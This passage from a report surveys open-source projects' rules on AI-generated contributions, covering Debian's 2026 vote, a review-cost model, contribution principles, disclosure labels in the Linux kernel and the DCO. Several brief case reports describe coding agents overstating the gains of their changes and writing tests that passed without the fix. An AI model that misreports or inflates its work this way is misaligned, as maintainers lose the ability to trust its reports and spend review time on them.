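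SourceHut (2026), a code-hosting company, faced the same problem when it added rules about language models to its terms of service. It says its reasons are more political and ethical than practical, but it doesn't turn all its convictions into policy. A platform rule based on its views about Palestine, for example, would bring controversy and extra work without achieving much. By that standard, an ethical ban is easier to justify where the project's own work is connected to the harm. postmarketOS can point to overloaded servers and open-source code in the training data, but its connection to layoffs elsewhere is much looser.

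### The Debian vote

Debian voted on the whole range of positions in August 2026. The ballot had eight proposals and the option "None of the above". The texts and results below come from Debian's *General Resolution* (2026). The last two columns show how many voters ranked each proposal higher and lower than the option named at the top.

| Proposal | What it would do | Against "None of the above" | Against proposal 5 |
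|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban LLM contributions via the Social Contract | Forbid any direct contribution written with AI assistance | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| 2. Allow AI-assisted contributions with conditions | Require legal checks, full understanding, and disclosure of substantial AI use | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| 3. Reject LLMs as far as practical | Ask everyone to avoid AI, require disclosure of any use, and ban AI-written messages | 176–230 | 127–272 |
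| 4. Accept AI contributions for Debian-specific work | Make submitters solely responsible, and have them mark AI-assisted work and sign it personally | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| 5. Responsible use of generative AI | Apply the existing standards, and encourage disclosure | 281–126 | (winner) |
| 6. A cautious approach | Encourage people to avoid AI where practical, without forbidding it | 276–133 | 130–210 |
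| 7. Debian is created by humans | Forbid AI output in direct contributions, but allow AI for research and criticism | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| 8. Climate destruction is a deal breaker | Condemn AI's use of resources and encourage people to avoid it, without forbidding it | 225–176 | 154–244 |

Even proposal 1 covered only work done for Debian itself, such as packaging, documentation and the project's own tools. The ban did not apply to software written by other projects, which makes up most of what Debian distributes, even if AI had helped write it. Supporters conceded that the ban could be hard to enforce. They called it a statement of intent and trusted the community to follow it in good faith.

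Developers ranked the options in order of preference. The count treats these rankings as a series of two-way contests, and it has three steps:

1. At least 49 voters must rank a proposal above "None of the above". The threshold depends on the number of developers, which was 1,045. All eight proposals passed.
2. More voters must rank the proposal above "None of the above" than below it. Proposal 1 needed three times as many, because it would have amended the Social Contract, Debian's founding statement of its commitments.
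3. Among the proposals that remain, the winner is the one that beats each of the others in a two-way contest. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet winner. Debian has a further procedure for cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but it wasn't needed here.

Proposals 1 and 3 failed at the second step. The ban would also have failed under a simple majority, since far more voters ranked it below "None of the above" than above it. Proposal 5 beat all the others, including the two eliminated earlier.

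Debian (2026) counted 425 ranked ballots. Of these, 281 (66%) ranked the winner above "None of the above", and 65% did the same for proposal 6. Many voters must have done both, so these percentages are not shares of the vote and don't add up to 100%.

The vote also showed some support for restrictions. Proposal 7 would have kept AI output out of direct contributions, and a narrow majority preferred it to passing nothing. The winning proposal's closest contest was against proposal 2, which it beat by 203 votes to 148, with 74 voters expressing no preference. In Yang and colleagues' terms, Debian's developers chose to judge the work by the existing standard, and allowing AI on conditions came second.

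The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits AI. It sets these expectations:

- AI-assisted work must meet the same standards of quality, correctness, maintainability and legal compliance as any other work.
- Contributors should understand, review and test AI output, and change it where necessary, before they submit it. They remain responsible for it.
- They should consider where the material came from and avoid submitting anything whose legal status they can't reasonably justify. Debian takes no position on whether AI output is subject to copyright.
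- They should not give passwords, private messages or unpublished security reports to outside AI services without authorisation.
- They should discuss large or automated changes with the project first, and a person must oversee any such process and answer for it.
- Debian encourages them to disclose AI assistance but doesn't require it.

Much of this already applied to Debian's contributors. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that a reviewer has the same evidence as a year earlier, the change itself. Dana could submit her cache to Debian without mentioning the agent, and a reviewer who wanted to know whether she had used one would have to ask.

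Slashdot's *Debian Decides* reports that Marc Haber, who proposed the winning text, wrote after Debian's vote that he regretted the loss of contributors, though he thought some would have left whichever side won. He also thought it was too early for a final decision. The text describes Debian's position at the time of the vote, and the project can change it later without another ballot. In *Interim Policy on Use of Generative AI*, a member of F-Droid, which runs a catalogue of free Android apps, proposed borrowing Debian's text until F-Droid could agree on its own.

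### How policies change

Most AI policies are new. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 dedicated policy files from the 10,000 most popular repositories. Maintainers created 84 of them in 2026, and by August they had revised about half of the 92 at least once. The revised files tended to grow, from a median of 45 lines to 50.

Only 31 of the 196 commit messages clearly explained a change. Eight of these were about stricter or clearer quality controls, seven about disclosure, and three about new restrictions on AI use. One maintainer summed up a revision as "gate contributions on evidence, not permission". This limited evidence suggests that maintainers adjust the conditions more often than they change their minds about whether to allow AI.

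Some projects later change their policy, in either direction. postmarketOS went from advice to a ban, while the maintainers of NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, removed their ban on AI-generated pull requests and wrote guidance for coding agents instead. The share of permissive policies rose from 78% in the earlier set of 118 to 83.3% in the set of 281. The second set covers twice as many repositories, plus the 36 added by hand, so the increase may come from the extra projects rather than from maintainers becoming more welcoming.

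## Principles for an acceptable AI-generated contribution

Maintainers can't read everything, whatever their project's position on AI, so they need some idea of which contributions deserve their time. Robles and German treat review as an investment under uncertainty, because a maintainer puts in the hours before finding out whether the change is good and whether its author will contribute again. They use this model and the policies they collected to derive twelve principles for acceptable AI-generated contributions.

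### Review as an investment

Before agents, maintainers could infer from the effort behind a plausible patch that its author had probably worked on it enough for a merge to be realistic. A newcomer who submitted a weak patch had at least shown enough interest to be worth teaching. Robles and German argue that AI weakens both signals, because an operator can now generate the patch, its description, the tests, the replies to reviewers and the revised versions.

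The *AI Tool Use Policy* of LLVM, a widely used collection of tools for building compilers, gives a similar account. LLVM's maintainers often used to review every change they received because sending one was a sign of interest from a possible long-term contributor. Their "golden rule" now is that a contribution must be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. The policy calls contributions that fail this test "extractive", a term from the writer Nadia Eghbal.

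Robles and German don't write their model as a formula, but a simple version would be to review a contribution if

**pV + qD > C**

where

- p is the chance that the maintainers will merge the change, and V is its value if they do;
- q is the chance that the contributor will stay, and D is the value of that person's later work;
- C is the cost of the review.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. All are in hours of maintainers' time, with V = 10, D = 30 and C = 4.

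| Case | p | q | pV | qD | Expected return | Worth a 4-hour review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort is still a good signal | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| Anyone can generate a plausible patch | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | No |

In the first case, the benefit of the change alone would only equal the effort of reviewing it. The review is worthwhile because the contributor might stay, which is the bet on people that Cro describes. Cro counts Frank Denis's work on Zig's cryptography library among the bets that succeeded, and wouldn't know how to put a value on that work.

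A maintainer usually can't tell which case a pull request belongs to. If 30% of the queue is of the first kind, the average return is about 3.2 hours, so reviewing everything loses time, but closing everything unread throws away the good work. If a half-hour check could separate the two kinds perfectly, the maintainer would gain a net 0.4 hours per pull request. A signal that is hard to fake is therefore very valuable to a project, even if looking for it takes time.

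*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience about which signals make a newcomer's AI-written pull request credible. Of these, 82.4% rated a professional response to the first feedback as having high or extreme influence, and 81.2% rated testing evidence that way. Only 21.3% did so for a stated intention to keep contributing, which takes no effort to write. But responses to feedback are also becoming easy to produce. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) reports that review comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes.

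Contributors can also improve the balance by making a change smaller, simpler or more useful, as LLVM's maintainers advise. If the contributor cut the second pull request down until it took one hour to review, the return of 1.6 hours would justify reviewing it.

### Evidence that the odds have changed

There is some evidence that p has fallen. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller et al., 2026) estimated how 294 widely used projects would have developed if nothing had changed in 2025. The share of one-time contributors' pull requests that maintainers merged was about 18% below that estimate. The method can't separate the effect of AI from other changes that year, though the timing fits what maintainers were reporting.

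The chance of a merge also depends heavily on who submits the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 changes in which coding agents tried to make software faster. Maintainers merged 57% of the 1,105 they had decided on, but only 3 of the 48 from accounts that GitHub listed as having no association with the project. The merge rate was 70% where a project had already merged at least 20 pull requests from the same agent, and 37% where the agent was new to the project. Maintainers may be using the track record to estimate p, or some projects may have maintainers who are keener on agents.

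There is less evidence about how many newcomers stay. Mentors quoted by Afroz and colleagues say that a newcomer's mistakes used to show them where the person was confused, and that AI now hides those mistakes. That makes promising newcomers harder to recognize, but the mentors' accounts don't measure how many stay.

Lamb, who helps maintain the query engine Apache DataFusion, has changed priorities in a way that fits the model. Lamb used to put newcomers first, because the project needed coding capacity and teaching them was an investment, but now favours people who use the software or have contributed before. The reasoning concerns V as well as p and q. A maintainer can refine AI-generated code directly, so a person who only relays messages to an agent adds work without adding value.

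### What the formula leaves out

Robles and German name three returns on review, but the formula omits one of them, the protection of the project's architecture, maintainability and direction. A reviewer who explains why caching belongs outside the spreadsheet library may keep the next five caches out of the project, even if p is zero for this one. If that protection were worth 2.5 hours, the second case above would return 4.1 hours and just pass. Not every rejection adds this return, however, since maintainers can also keep out a bad patch by closing it unread.

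The formula also considers each pull request in isolation. Two contributions may both be worth reviewing when the maintainer has time for only one. Lamb admits that newcomers' pull requests have taken so much time that established contributors often wait weeks for a review. A maintainer with a full queue therefore has to rank contributions as well as apply a threshold.

Maintainers also don't spend C all at once. They can stop after five minutes if the description makes no sense, so they decide several times during a review whether to continue. V can be negative if a merged change does damage that nobody notices until later. And q depends partly on the maintainers, because a promising newcomer who gets no answer is less likely to return.

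The values also differ by type of contribution, but few policies reflect this. Of the 209 projects that Robles and German studied, only DuckDB, a database system, explicitly distinguishes bug fixes from new features. The reasoning is that people can verify whether a fix works, while a feature requires judgement about design. Several projects that accept disclosed AI code, including NumPy and SymPy, refuse AI-written bug reports. Tests can expose faulty code, but a maintainer may spend hours trying to reproduce a reported bug before concluding that it does not exist.

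LLVM's maintainers concede that nobody can weigh these factors objectively, and they leave the decision to the people who do the work. The formula is more useful for seeing which quantity a rule is meant to change than for calculating an answer.

### Five principles for the project

Robles and German began with what they knew about open-source collaboration, compared it with the policies, and discussed what the policies had missed. They kept a principle if they could trace it to a policy or thought it necessary to explain how contributors and maintainers depend on each other. They don't label the twelve principles individually, so the last column in the tables below comes from comparing each principle with what they report about the policies.

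| Principle | Condition | Purpose | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project autonomy | Each project may decide which uses of AI are valid. | Keeps authority with the project. | Inferred from how widely policies differ |
| Interpretive fairness | People judge AI use by its effects, without a reflex for or against it. | Prevents both blanket suspicion and uncritical acceptance. | Partly found: conditional policies object to careless use, not to AI as such |
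| Project risk boundaries | Every contribution stays within the project's limits on security, uncertainty, maintenance burden and provenance (where the work came from). | Guides screening, review and merging. | Found in the reasons projects give for their rules |
| Inclusive participation | Policies don't exclude people who need AI to overcome technical, language or knowledge barriers. | Keeps the pool of contributors from shrinking. | Inferred |
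| Autonomous agentic boundary | Each project states whether agents may submit work autonomously, and on what conditions. | Makes clear where a person must oversee the agent. | Partly found: some policies set this boundary, but the duty on every project is inferred |

LLVM's policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, except for one bot that the project council approved to maintain certain build files.

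### Five for the contributor and two for the maintainer

The contributor's principles are closer to the wording of actual policies. For example, all 34 conditional policies that Robles and German analysed require contributors to understand their work.

| Principle | Condition | Purpose | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A person understands the work well enough to explain, defend and revise it, responds to review with their own judgement, and deals with later problems. | Gives every contribution a responsible human. | Found |
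| No burden shifting | AI use doesn't push unreasonable testing, debugging, explanation or maintenance onto maintainers. | Protects the time available for review. | Found |
| Evidence for acceptance | The contributor supplies enough reasons, tests and answers for maintainers to have justified trust, even if they don't understand every part. | Lets maintainers decide without reconstructing the work. | Partly found: many policies require tests, but the standard of justified trust is inferred |
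| Signal integrity | AI use doesn't mislead maintainers about effort, understanding or risk. | Keeps signals informative. | Partly found in rules on disclosure and AI-written messages |
| Provenance discipline | The work has acceptable authorship, origin and licensing. | Reduces legal and security risks. | Found |

Two principles apply to maintainers. Under *accountability*, they remain responsible for triage, review, rejection and merging, so that a person stays in charge of the project. Under *review integrity*, they may use AI to summarise a contribution or flag problems, but they must evaluate it directly and base the decision on their own assessment. Robles and German observe that most policies address only the contributor, so both principles are mainly inferred. LLVM is a partial exception, because it forbids review tools that publish comments before a person has checked them.

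De Icaza has AI tools search a patch for flaws before he reads it, which seems compatible with review integrity. A maintainer who approved whatever those tools passed would violate the principle, even if the tools were more accurate than the maintainer.

### Applying them to the caching change

Suppose the maintainers of the spreadsheet library allow AI-generated code if the contributor understands it, and Dana's agent submits its 400-line cache at 2:10. The principles lead to these questions:

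| Principle | Question about the cache | Machine, reviewer or trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Project autonomy | Does the project have an AI rule that covers this change? | A machine can find the policy; a reviewer has to interpret it. |
| Interpretive fairness | Would the maintainers object to old numbers just as firmly if Dana had typed the code? | Mostly trust, though a reviewer could compare past decisions. |
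| Project risk boundaries | Does memory use stay within a limit, and can the project maintain 400 more lines? | A machine can measure memory; a reviewer judges the maintenance. |
| Inclusive participation | Could Dana take part if she needed AI to write in English? | A reviewer can judge the policy, but won't see the people it deterred. |
| Autonomous agentic boundary | Did Dana approve this submission, or was she asleep? | A machine can look for a recorded approval; whether she read the change is a matter of trust. |
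| Contributor's accountability | Can Dana explain what happens if a file changes between reads, and will she repair the cache later? | A reviewer can ask her for the explanation; the repair is a matter of trust. |
| No burden shifting | Did she test and debug the cache before sending it? | A machine can report failures; a reviewer judges how much work remains. |
| Evidence for acceptance | Is there a speed measurement, and a test that edits a file between reads? | A machine can run both; a reviewer decides whether they measure the right thing. |
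| Signal integrity | Does the description honestly convey her effort and the risks? | Mostly trust, though a reviewer may notice contradictions. |
| Provenance discipline | Did the agent reproduce code under an incompatible licence? | A machine can search for known matches; the rest is trust. |
| Maintainer's accountability | Will the person who merges the cache answer for it? | A machine can record who merged it; the rest is trust. |
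| Review integrity | Did that person reach their own judgement? | Mostly trust; a machine sees only the approval. |

Software can gather facts for most of these questions but can't settle many of them alone. Among the agents' pull requests that Qi and colleagues collected, caching was the most common main technique, used in 20% of the fixes. In one case that closely resembles Dana's, Copilot built a caching service for GitButler, a tool for managing changes to code, altering 188 lines across five files besides the tests. One test requested a user's name twice and confirmed that the software looked it up only once, which showed that the cache worked but not that anyone needed it. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the project already had a caching system.

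In another case, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, merged a 19-line fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was supposed to store frequency data so that zooming wouldn't recompute it. But the new code never recorded which audio the stored data belonged to, so the library still recomputed the data each time it drew from decoded audio. A person had approved the change, but it is hard to tell from the record how carefully he had read it.

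A description can mislead without anyone intending it. Copilot submitted a cache to a project that improves graphics in the game Skyrim, and a reviewer asked what it would save in practice. Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described", and the pull request was closed within hours.

Contributors should expect questions about an AI-generated change even if it passes every automated test. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 23.0% of respondents said they would be likely to accept a person's performance change without further explanation once the tests had passed, compared with 12.1% for an AI-generated change. The question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the true effect of authorship may be smaller. Most reviewers wanted an explanation in either case.

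### Autonomy against inclusion

Project autonomy lets maintainers ban AI altogether, but inclusive participation forbids policies that shut out people who can't take part without it. Zig's ban extends to prose, so a good programmer who relies on AI to write English could object on grounds of inclusion, and Zig's team could defend the ban on grounds of autonomy. Robles and German don't say which principle should prevail. They call their framework a design aid rather than a prescription and expect policies to differ, which suggests that autonomy takes precedence in practice. If so, maintainers should consider the harm of excluding people but may still adopt a policy that does, even though the inclusion principle is worded as a prohibition.

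AI translation needn't reduce a contributor's understanding of the code. LLVM's maintainers strongly recommend that people write their own descriptions, but accept tools for translation and copy-editing. A lack of programming knowledge is harder to accommodate than a language barrier. If Dana couldn't follow the cache at all, she could submit it with AI's help but couldn't defend it, so accepting it would conflict with the contributor's duty of accountability. She could still describe the slow spreadsheet in an issue and let someone else write the fix.

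### Effects against ethical refusal

Interpretive fairness means judging AI by its effects. The postmarketOS ban on AI seems to fail this test, because it would exclude even a flawless AI-generated driver. Its developers could reply that they are judging effects such as energy use and the treatment of workers, rather than effects on the code. A considered objection to those effects is hardly a reflex. On that reading, the principle would allow almost any ban with a stated reason.

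Under a narrower reading, only effects on the project count. This would rule out bans made on ethical grounds, but not necessarily Zig's ban, which is based on the team's experience with AI users. Zig's policy still rejects careful users along with careless ones, which saves review time but is unfair to the careful users. Robles and German also advise projects to state which values their policies protect, and they treat ethical and community values as legitimate reasons for policies to differ, so the broader reading is probably closer to what they mean.

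Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers tended to consider stricter treatment fair when the reason for it was a lack of effort rather than AI authorship. This finding supports requiring contributors to test and explain their changes. It doesn't settle the ethical dispute, because the survey covered the burden of review, not whether a community may refuse to use a technology it considers harmful.

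### Evidence in place of understanding

The evidence principle allows a maintainer to accept work without understanding every part of it. SciActive, a software project with a "Human Contribution Policy", disagrees. Robles and German also quote its argument that users implicitly trust the maintainers to understand the code. This conflict will matter more if agents write correct changes that are too long or intricate for a volunteer to follow.

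Strong evidence that a contribution is correct can replace some understanding of it. LLVM's policy gives the example of a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's behaviour. The policy calls the proof "a strong signal of value and correctness". A reviewer who trusts the tool needn't retrace every step. For Dana's cache, a comparable proof would show that the library returns the same numbers with and without the cache, whatever edits someone makes between reads. The maintainers would still have to check that the proof covers the right property and decide whether they want a cache.

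Ordinary tests are much weaker. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged performance fixes that came with changes to tests. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen changed the software's behaviour on untested inputs in ways their descriptions didn't mention. The tests could run on the old code for 28 of the fixes, and in 17 of those cases they also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix had improved anything. The researchers chose fixes that were practical to run, and newer agents may do better, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

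Even code with a perfect proof may need repairs later. If a new version of the library changes how it opens files, for example, somebody has to adapt the cache. Cro expects Zig's contributors to stay responsible for their code for a while after the merge, which they can do only if they understand it. Maintainers who rely on evidence rather than the contributor's understanding need another plan for repairs, such as having an agent make them or keeping the cache separate enough to remove.

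## What contributors must declare about AI use and the right to submit

A maintainer who reads Dana's cache closely can find its faults, but can't reliably tell whether an agent wrote it or where the code came from. Many projects therefore ask contributors to disclose whether and how they used AI, and to certify with a DCO sign-off that they have the right to submit the work. Maintainers mostly have to take the contributor's word for both.

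### From "Generated-by" to "Assisted-by"

In June 2023, the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, introduced an influential label for AI use. Contributors were asked to name any generative AI tool in the commit message, for example after "Generated-by:". The guidance, as quoted by Manita and Amari, calls this "a recommended practice" rather than a duty. Apache hoped that software could later collect the labels into a file listing the AI tools used in each release.

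The OpenInfra Foundation, which supports the cloud software OpenStack and related projects, copied the label and made it mandatory. In 2025 it added a second label, "Assisted-By", for work in which AI had helped a human author. Manita and Amari observe that this rule became stricter when it was copied, although rules are usually expected to weaken as they pass from one organisation to another.

The two levels have since more or less merged. In its revision of 25 September 2026, the OpenInfra Foundation recommends "Assisted-By" for new work, although it still accepts "Generated-By". Contributors must add a label when AI tools "materially shape a contribution", and explain how much of the change came from the tool. They also supply any prompts or background that a reviewer needs. Under these rules, a fix for Dana's cache might have a commit message like this invented one:

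```
Check for edited files before using the cache

The cache returned old numbers if a file changed between two reads. Compare the file's size and modification time first, and read the sheet again if either has changed.

An agent wrote the code from my description of the bug. I reviewed it and wrote the test, which edits a file between two reads.

Assisted-by: ExampleAgent
Signed-off-by: Dana Example <dana@example.org>
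```

The last two lines have a fixed form, so software can search thousands of commits for them. The sign-off covers the whole commit, including the parts the agent wrote.

OpenInfra tells reviewers not to reject work because of its AI label, and to consider removing the label before the merge if people substantially rework the change during review. Removing it describes the finished code more fairly but leaves a poorer record of where the code came from, since passages the model copied from elsewhere could remain.

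### The Linux kernel adopts a label and drops it

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have changed their rule on declaring AI use twice in 2026. In July 2025, Gilbert (2025) had proposed in *docs: submitting-patches: (AI?) Tool disclosure tag* that contributors declare automatically generated code. Konstantin Ryabitsev objected that developers had long used other tools to format code and generate documentation and tests without having to declare them.

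At a summit later that year, the maintainers agreed that contributors should disclose their tools. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, promised to write the rule down but not to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, thought that the ordinary text of a commit message would do. The developers chose a label anyway, and its format changed over the following months:

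| Version | What contributors should add | Example in the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.0, spring 2026 | The AI tool and model version, plus any specialised analysis tools | `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse` |
| Summer 2026 | The fact that a language model helped, plus any specialised analysis tools | `Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse` |
| Current | No label | None |

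The first example comes from *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation, and the second from a later version of that document. Coccinelle and sparse are conventional programs for analysing code.

In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Brauner (2026) proposed the shorter attribution form because model names gave reviewers little information and provided "free advertising to proprietary software companies". Theodore Ts'o added that some developers use unreleased models whose names they can't reveal (quoted in Chehab's 2026 reply on the kernel mailing list).

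Another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed a patch to abolish the label, arguing that many people ignored the rule, that it advertised AI products, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, said that at least one maintainer was already removing the labels before applying patches.

Levin himself proposed removing the label in October. About 10% of the 18,533 commits examined for Linux 7.3 had it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers believed that AI use was much more widespread. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the label out on purpose. Corbet had tried to make the rule better known in March with *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*, which put a pointer in the main submission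 guide in the hope that "a few more contributors will see it".

Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, argued that clear expectations about AI are useful even if some people ignore them. Torvalds replied that the project would not make "stupid rules" against using particular tools, and that what counts is whether developers understand their work. His reply was aimed at restrictions on AI, but requiring contributors to mention a tool doesn't forbid them to use it.

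Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported on 15 October that key kernel maintainers had decided to drop the AI tag requirement. A day later, Linuxiac cautioned that they had not yet merged the change. The kernel documentation no longer contains the section on attribution.

Kernel maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post critical of the decision, quotes a report by the Linux news site LWN that this information should go in the cover letter. The cover letter introduces a series of patches and doesn't become part of the code's permanent history. During the July debate, a reply to Layton noted that a separate kernel document on generated content asks for disclosure with or without the label.

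### What other projects ask for

In the survey of 281 AI policies by Hora and colleagues, 137 (48.8%) require disclosure and 13 (4.6%) explicitly make it optional. The remaining 131 give no guidance. Projects that do ask for disclosure disagree about where it should go and what it should contain:

| Where | Mentions | What | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request description | 68 | How the contributor used AI | 56 |
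| Commit message | 28 | Name of the agent | 40 |
| Issue description | 6 | Extent of AI use | 16 |
| Comment | 2 | Model version | 9 |
| Comment in the code | 1 | Which code AI generated | 1 |

An AI disclosure in a commit message goes with every copy of the code, while one in a pull request description usually stays on the hosting platform. Some projects, such as the design program FreeCAD, ask for both.

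The "Co-Authored-By" label means different things in different projects. Kafka, an Apache project for handling streams of data, accepts it as a way to declare an AI tool. OpenInfra treats it as a statement that a human contributor takes responsibility. The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, tell contributors to remove any such labels that name a language model. Some coding agents add the label by default, so a contributor who keeps the default settings will follow one project's rule and break another's. An agent that fills in the label itself can also name the wrong vendor.

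### What maintainers can do with the answer

The label's most immediate use is in review. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, argued in July for keeping it because he wanted a "signal" to review a patch as AI work. He didn't care which model the contributor named. Another participant had no interest in statistics either, and wanted to know "how do I review this patch". For Dana's cache, a reviewer might first check whether the test exercises the new code, since Qi and colleagues found many tests by agents that also passed without the fix.

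Labels can also help with an audit years later. If somebody discovered that a model had reproduced protected code, maintainers could search for other commits the model had helped write. The kernel's first format would have allowed this search, but the second left out the model's name. This removed the advertising, but also much of the label's value for tracing a legal problem.

An audit can also address engineering questions. When an early test version of Linux 7.3 was unusually large, Torvalds half-jokingly blamed AI. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the kernel already had a label for declaring AI use, which someone could use to check. But because so many contributors left it out, a count would have given only a lower limit on AI's share.

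Researchers also depend on these traces, and Hora and colleagues note that disclosure rules determine what anyone can measure about AI in open source. Kernel developers no longer have to add the label, so the number of labelled kernel commits could fall even as AI use rises.

Disclosure can also protect trust within a project. Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code* describes a dispute at GZDoom, a modern engine for the game Doom, after people found that a leading developer had used AI-generated patches without saying so. He told critics they could make their own version, and most of the contributors left to do so. The article concludes that developers are often angrier about dishonesty than about AI. One case can't establish that, and the contributors may have had other grievances, but it suggests that finding out about AI use later can be worse than knowing from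 the start.

### Why a duty to disclose may not work

Contributors first have to know what counts as AI use. In the kernel debate, one developer asked how much help should require the label, and listed cases such as generating a whole patch from one prompt and carefully reviewing a model's patch before sending it. An automatically completed line of code is even harder to judge, because the programmer may not realise that a language model supplied it. Debian's fourth proposal acknowledged this difficulty and would have trusted contributors to decide, with the advice to add a label when in doubt.

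AI reviewers make it even harder to decide which patches count as AI-assisted. The kernel has a review bot called Sashiko, and Posch reports that developers run several leading models on each patch to filter out false findings. If an AI reviewer's advice counted as assistance, nearly every patch might need a label, and maintainers would then learn nothing from it.

Ryabitsev (2026) suggested recording the tasks the AI helped with instead, and had taught an agent to write lines such as "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]" ("codegen" means generating code). A list of tasks would help a reviewer more than a model's name, provided the list is accurate.

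The missing labels also make unlabelled commits harder to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that AI had helped with 40 of every 100 kernel commits and that 10 had the label. Then 30 of the 90 unlabelled commits, or one in three, would still involve AI. A maintainer could conclude very little from a missing label, even though the labels that were present could be trusted.

Declaring AI use may also put honest contributors at a disadvantage. Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if it was AI-generated than if a person wrote it, so contributors who declare AI use may face questions that those who hide it avoid. One developer considered the kernel's rule impossible to enforce because contributors can deny using AI and nobody has definite proof. The developer wrote that this had probably already happened with patches to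 the kernel's memory management. In July, Kroah-Hartman accepted that risk and thought contributors who lied would be to blame, but by October he supported dropping the requirement.

A stricter rule may also hurt honest contributors. The Deno project, which makes a program for running JavaScript, promises not to penalize contributors for using AI but rejects pull requests if it suspects they have hidden it. Someone whose careful writing resembles a chatbot's could have a good contribution rejected.

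Debian left disclosure voluntary. The second proposal in its vote would have asked contributors to disclose AI use in messages and bug discussions as well as in code, in whatever form they chose. But the proposals also differed in other ways, so the vote doesn't show how many developers objected specifically to compulsory disclosure.

The kernel and Debian have given up different amounts. A reviewer can learn most of what Kroah-Hartman wanted to know from a sentence in a cover letter. Audits and research require a searchable label that stays with the code and that most AI users actually add. A project that can't achieve that may do better to ask contributors in each pull request what the AI did and what they checked.

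### The DCO applied to model output

The second declaration goes back to a lawsuit. In 2003 the software company SCO sued IBM, claiming among other things that IBM had put protected Unix code into Linux. Kernel developers introduced the DCO so that they could trace who had vouched for each change. To sign off, a contributor must be able to certify clause (a), (b) or (c), and must always accept clause (d):

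| Clause | What the contributor certifies | Can Dana say this about her agent's cache? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | They created the contribution "in whole or in part" and have the right to submit it under the project's licence. | Plausibly, if she designed or rewrote part of it. It is doubtful if she typed one sentence and sent the result. |
| (b) | It builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence lets them submit it. | Yes, if the agent adapted a cache whose source and licence she knows. Model output alone comes with no such licence. |
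| (c) | Another person who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave it to them, and they haven't changed it. | No. The agent isn't a person and can't certify anything. |
| (d) | They agree that the project will keep a public record of the contribution and their sign-off. | Yes, whoever wrote the code. |

Most AI-generated contributions therefore depend on clause (a), which covers work the contributor created "in part". A contributor who chose the design, corrected the code and wrote the tests can reasonably claim to have created part of the result. But the clause sets no minimum, so two people could disagree in good faith about whether a detailed prompt is enough.

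The right to submit is harder to be sure of. Nobody can object if the output copies nobody's work. But if it reproduces protected code without permission, Dana's statement is false even if she made it in good faith, because only clause (b) contains the words "to the best of my knowledge". Programmers who write by hand can also reproduce protected code from memory, but they usually know what they have read or copied, whereas Dana doesn't know what her agent's model was trained on.

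QEMU's maintainers chose their ban partly because they think it is unclear how a contributor could satisfy clause (b) or (c) for such output. A less restrictive project could treat the sign-off as a promise of reasonable care. Dana could truthfully state that she had read the tool's terms, looked for matching code and found none. Debian's rule about material whose legal status contributors "cannot reasonably justify" is close to this standard. However, contributors who sign off under the DCO as written promise more than reasonable care.

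The Linux kernel allows AI-generated code but forbids agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The ban also means a person has to act before a patch is submitted. Under the kernel's procedure for finding and fixing bugs, an AI assistant prepares the fix without the line. A person then reviews it, adds their own sign-off and sends it, since the assistant "must never send anything itself".

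### Why OpenJDK allows only private use

OpenJDK, which develops the main open-source version of the Java platform, has a stricter declaration and a stricter AI rule. Its interim policy lets people use generative AI privately to understand, debug and review code, and to do research. They may not contribute anything the AI generated, including code, images, pull request text and emails to the project.

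The legal reason is the Oracle Contributor Agreement, which contributors sign before OpenJDK takes their work. It requires them to own the rights in what they submit and to share those rights with Oracle, which leads the project. The DCO is looser, since clause (b) lets a contributor pass on someone else's code under that person's licence. If Dana's agent wrote the cache and US law gives nobody copyright in it, she has no rights to share with Oracle. If the cache reproduces another programmer's code, the rights belong to that programmer.

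Private use avoids both problems. When Dana asks a model why a function crashes and then writes the fix herself, the model's text stays on her computer. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, because she could retype the model's solution line by line, and retyping doesn't make it hers. OpenJDK also gives reasons other than ownership, including the burden on reviewers and the security of widely used software.

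### Can anyone own the output?

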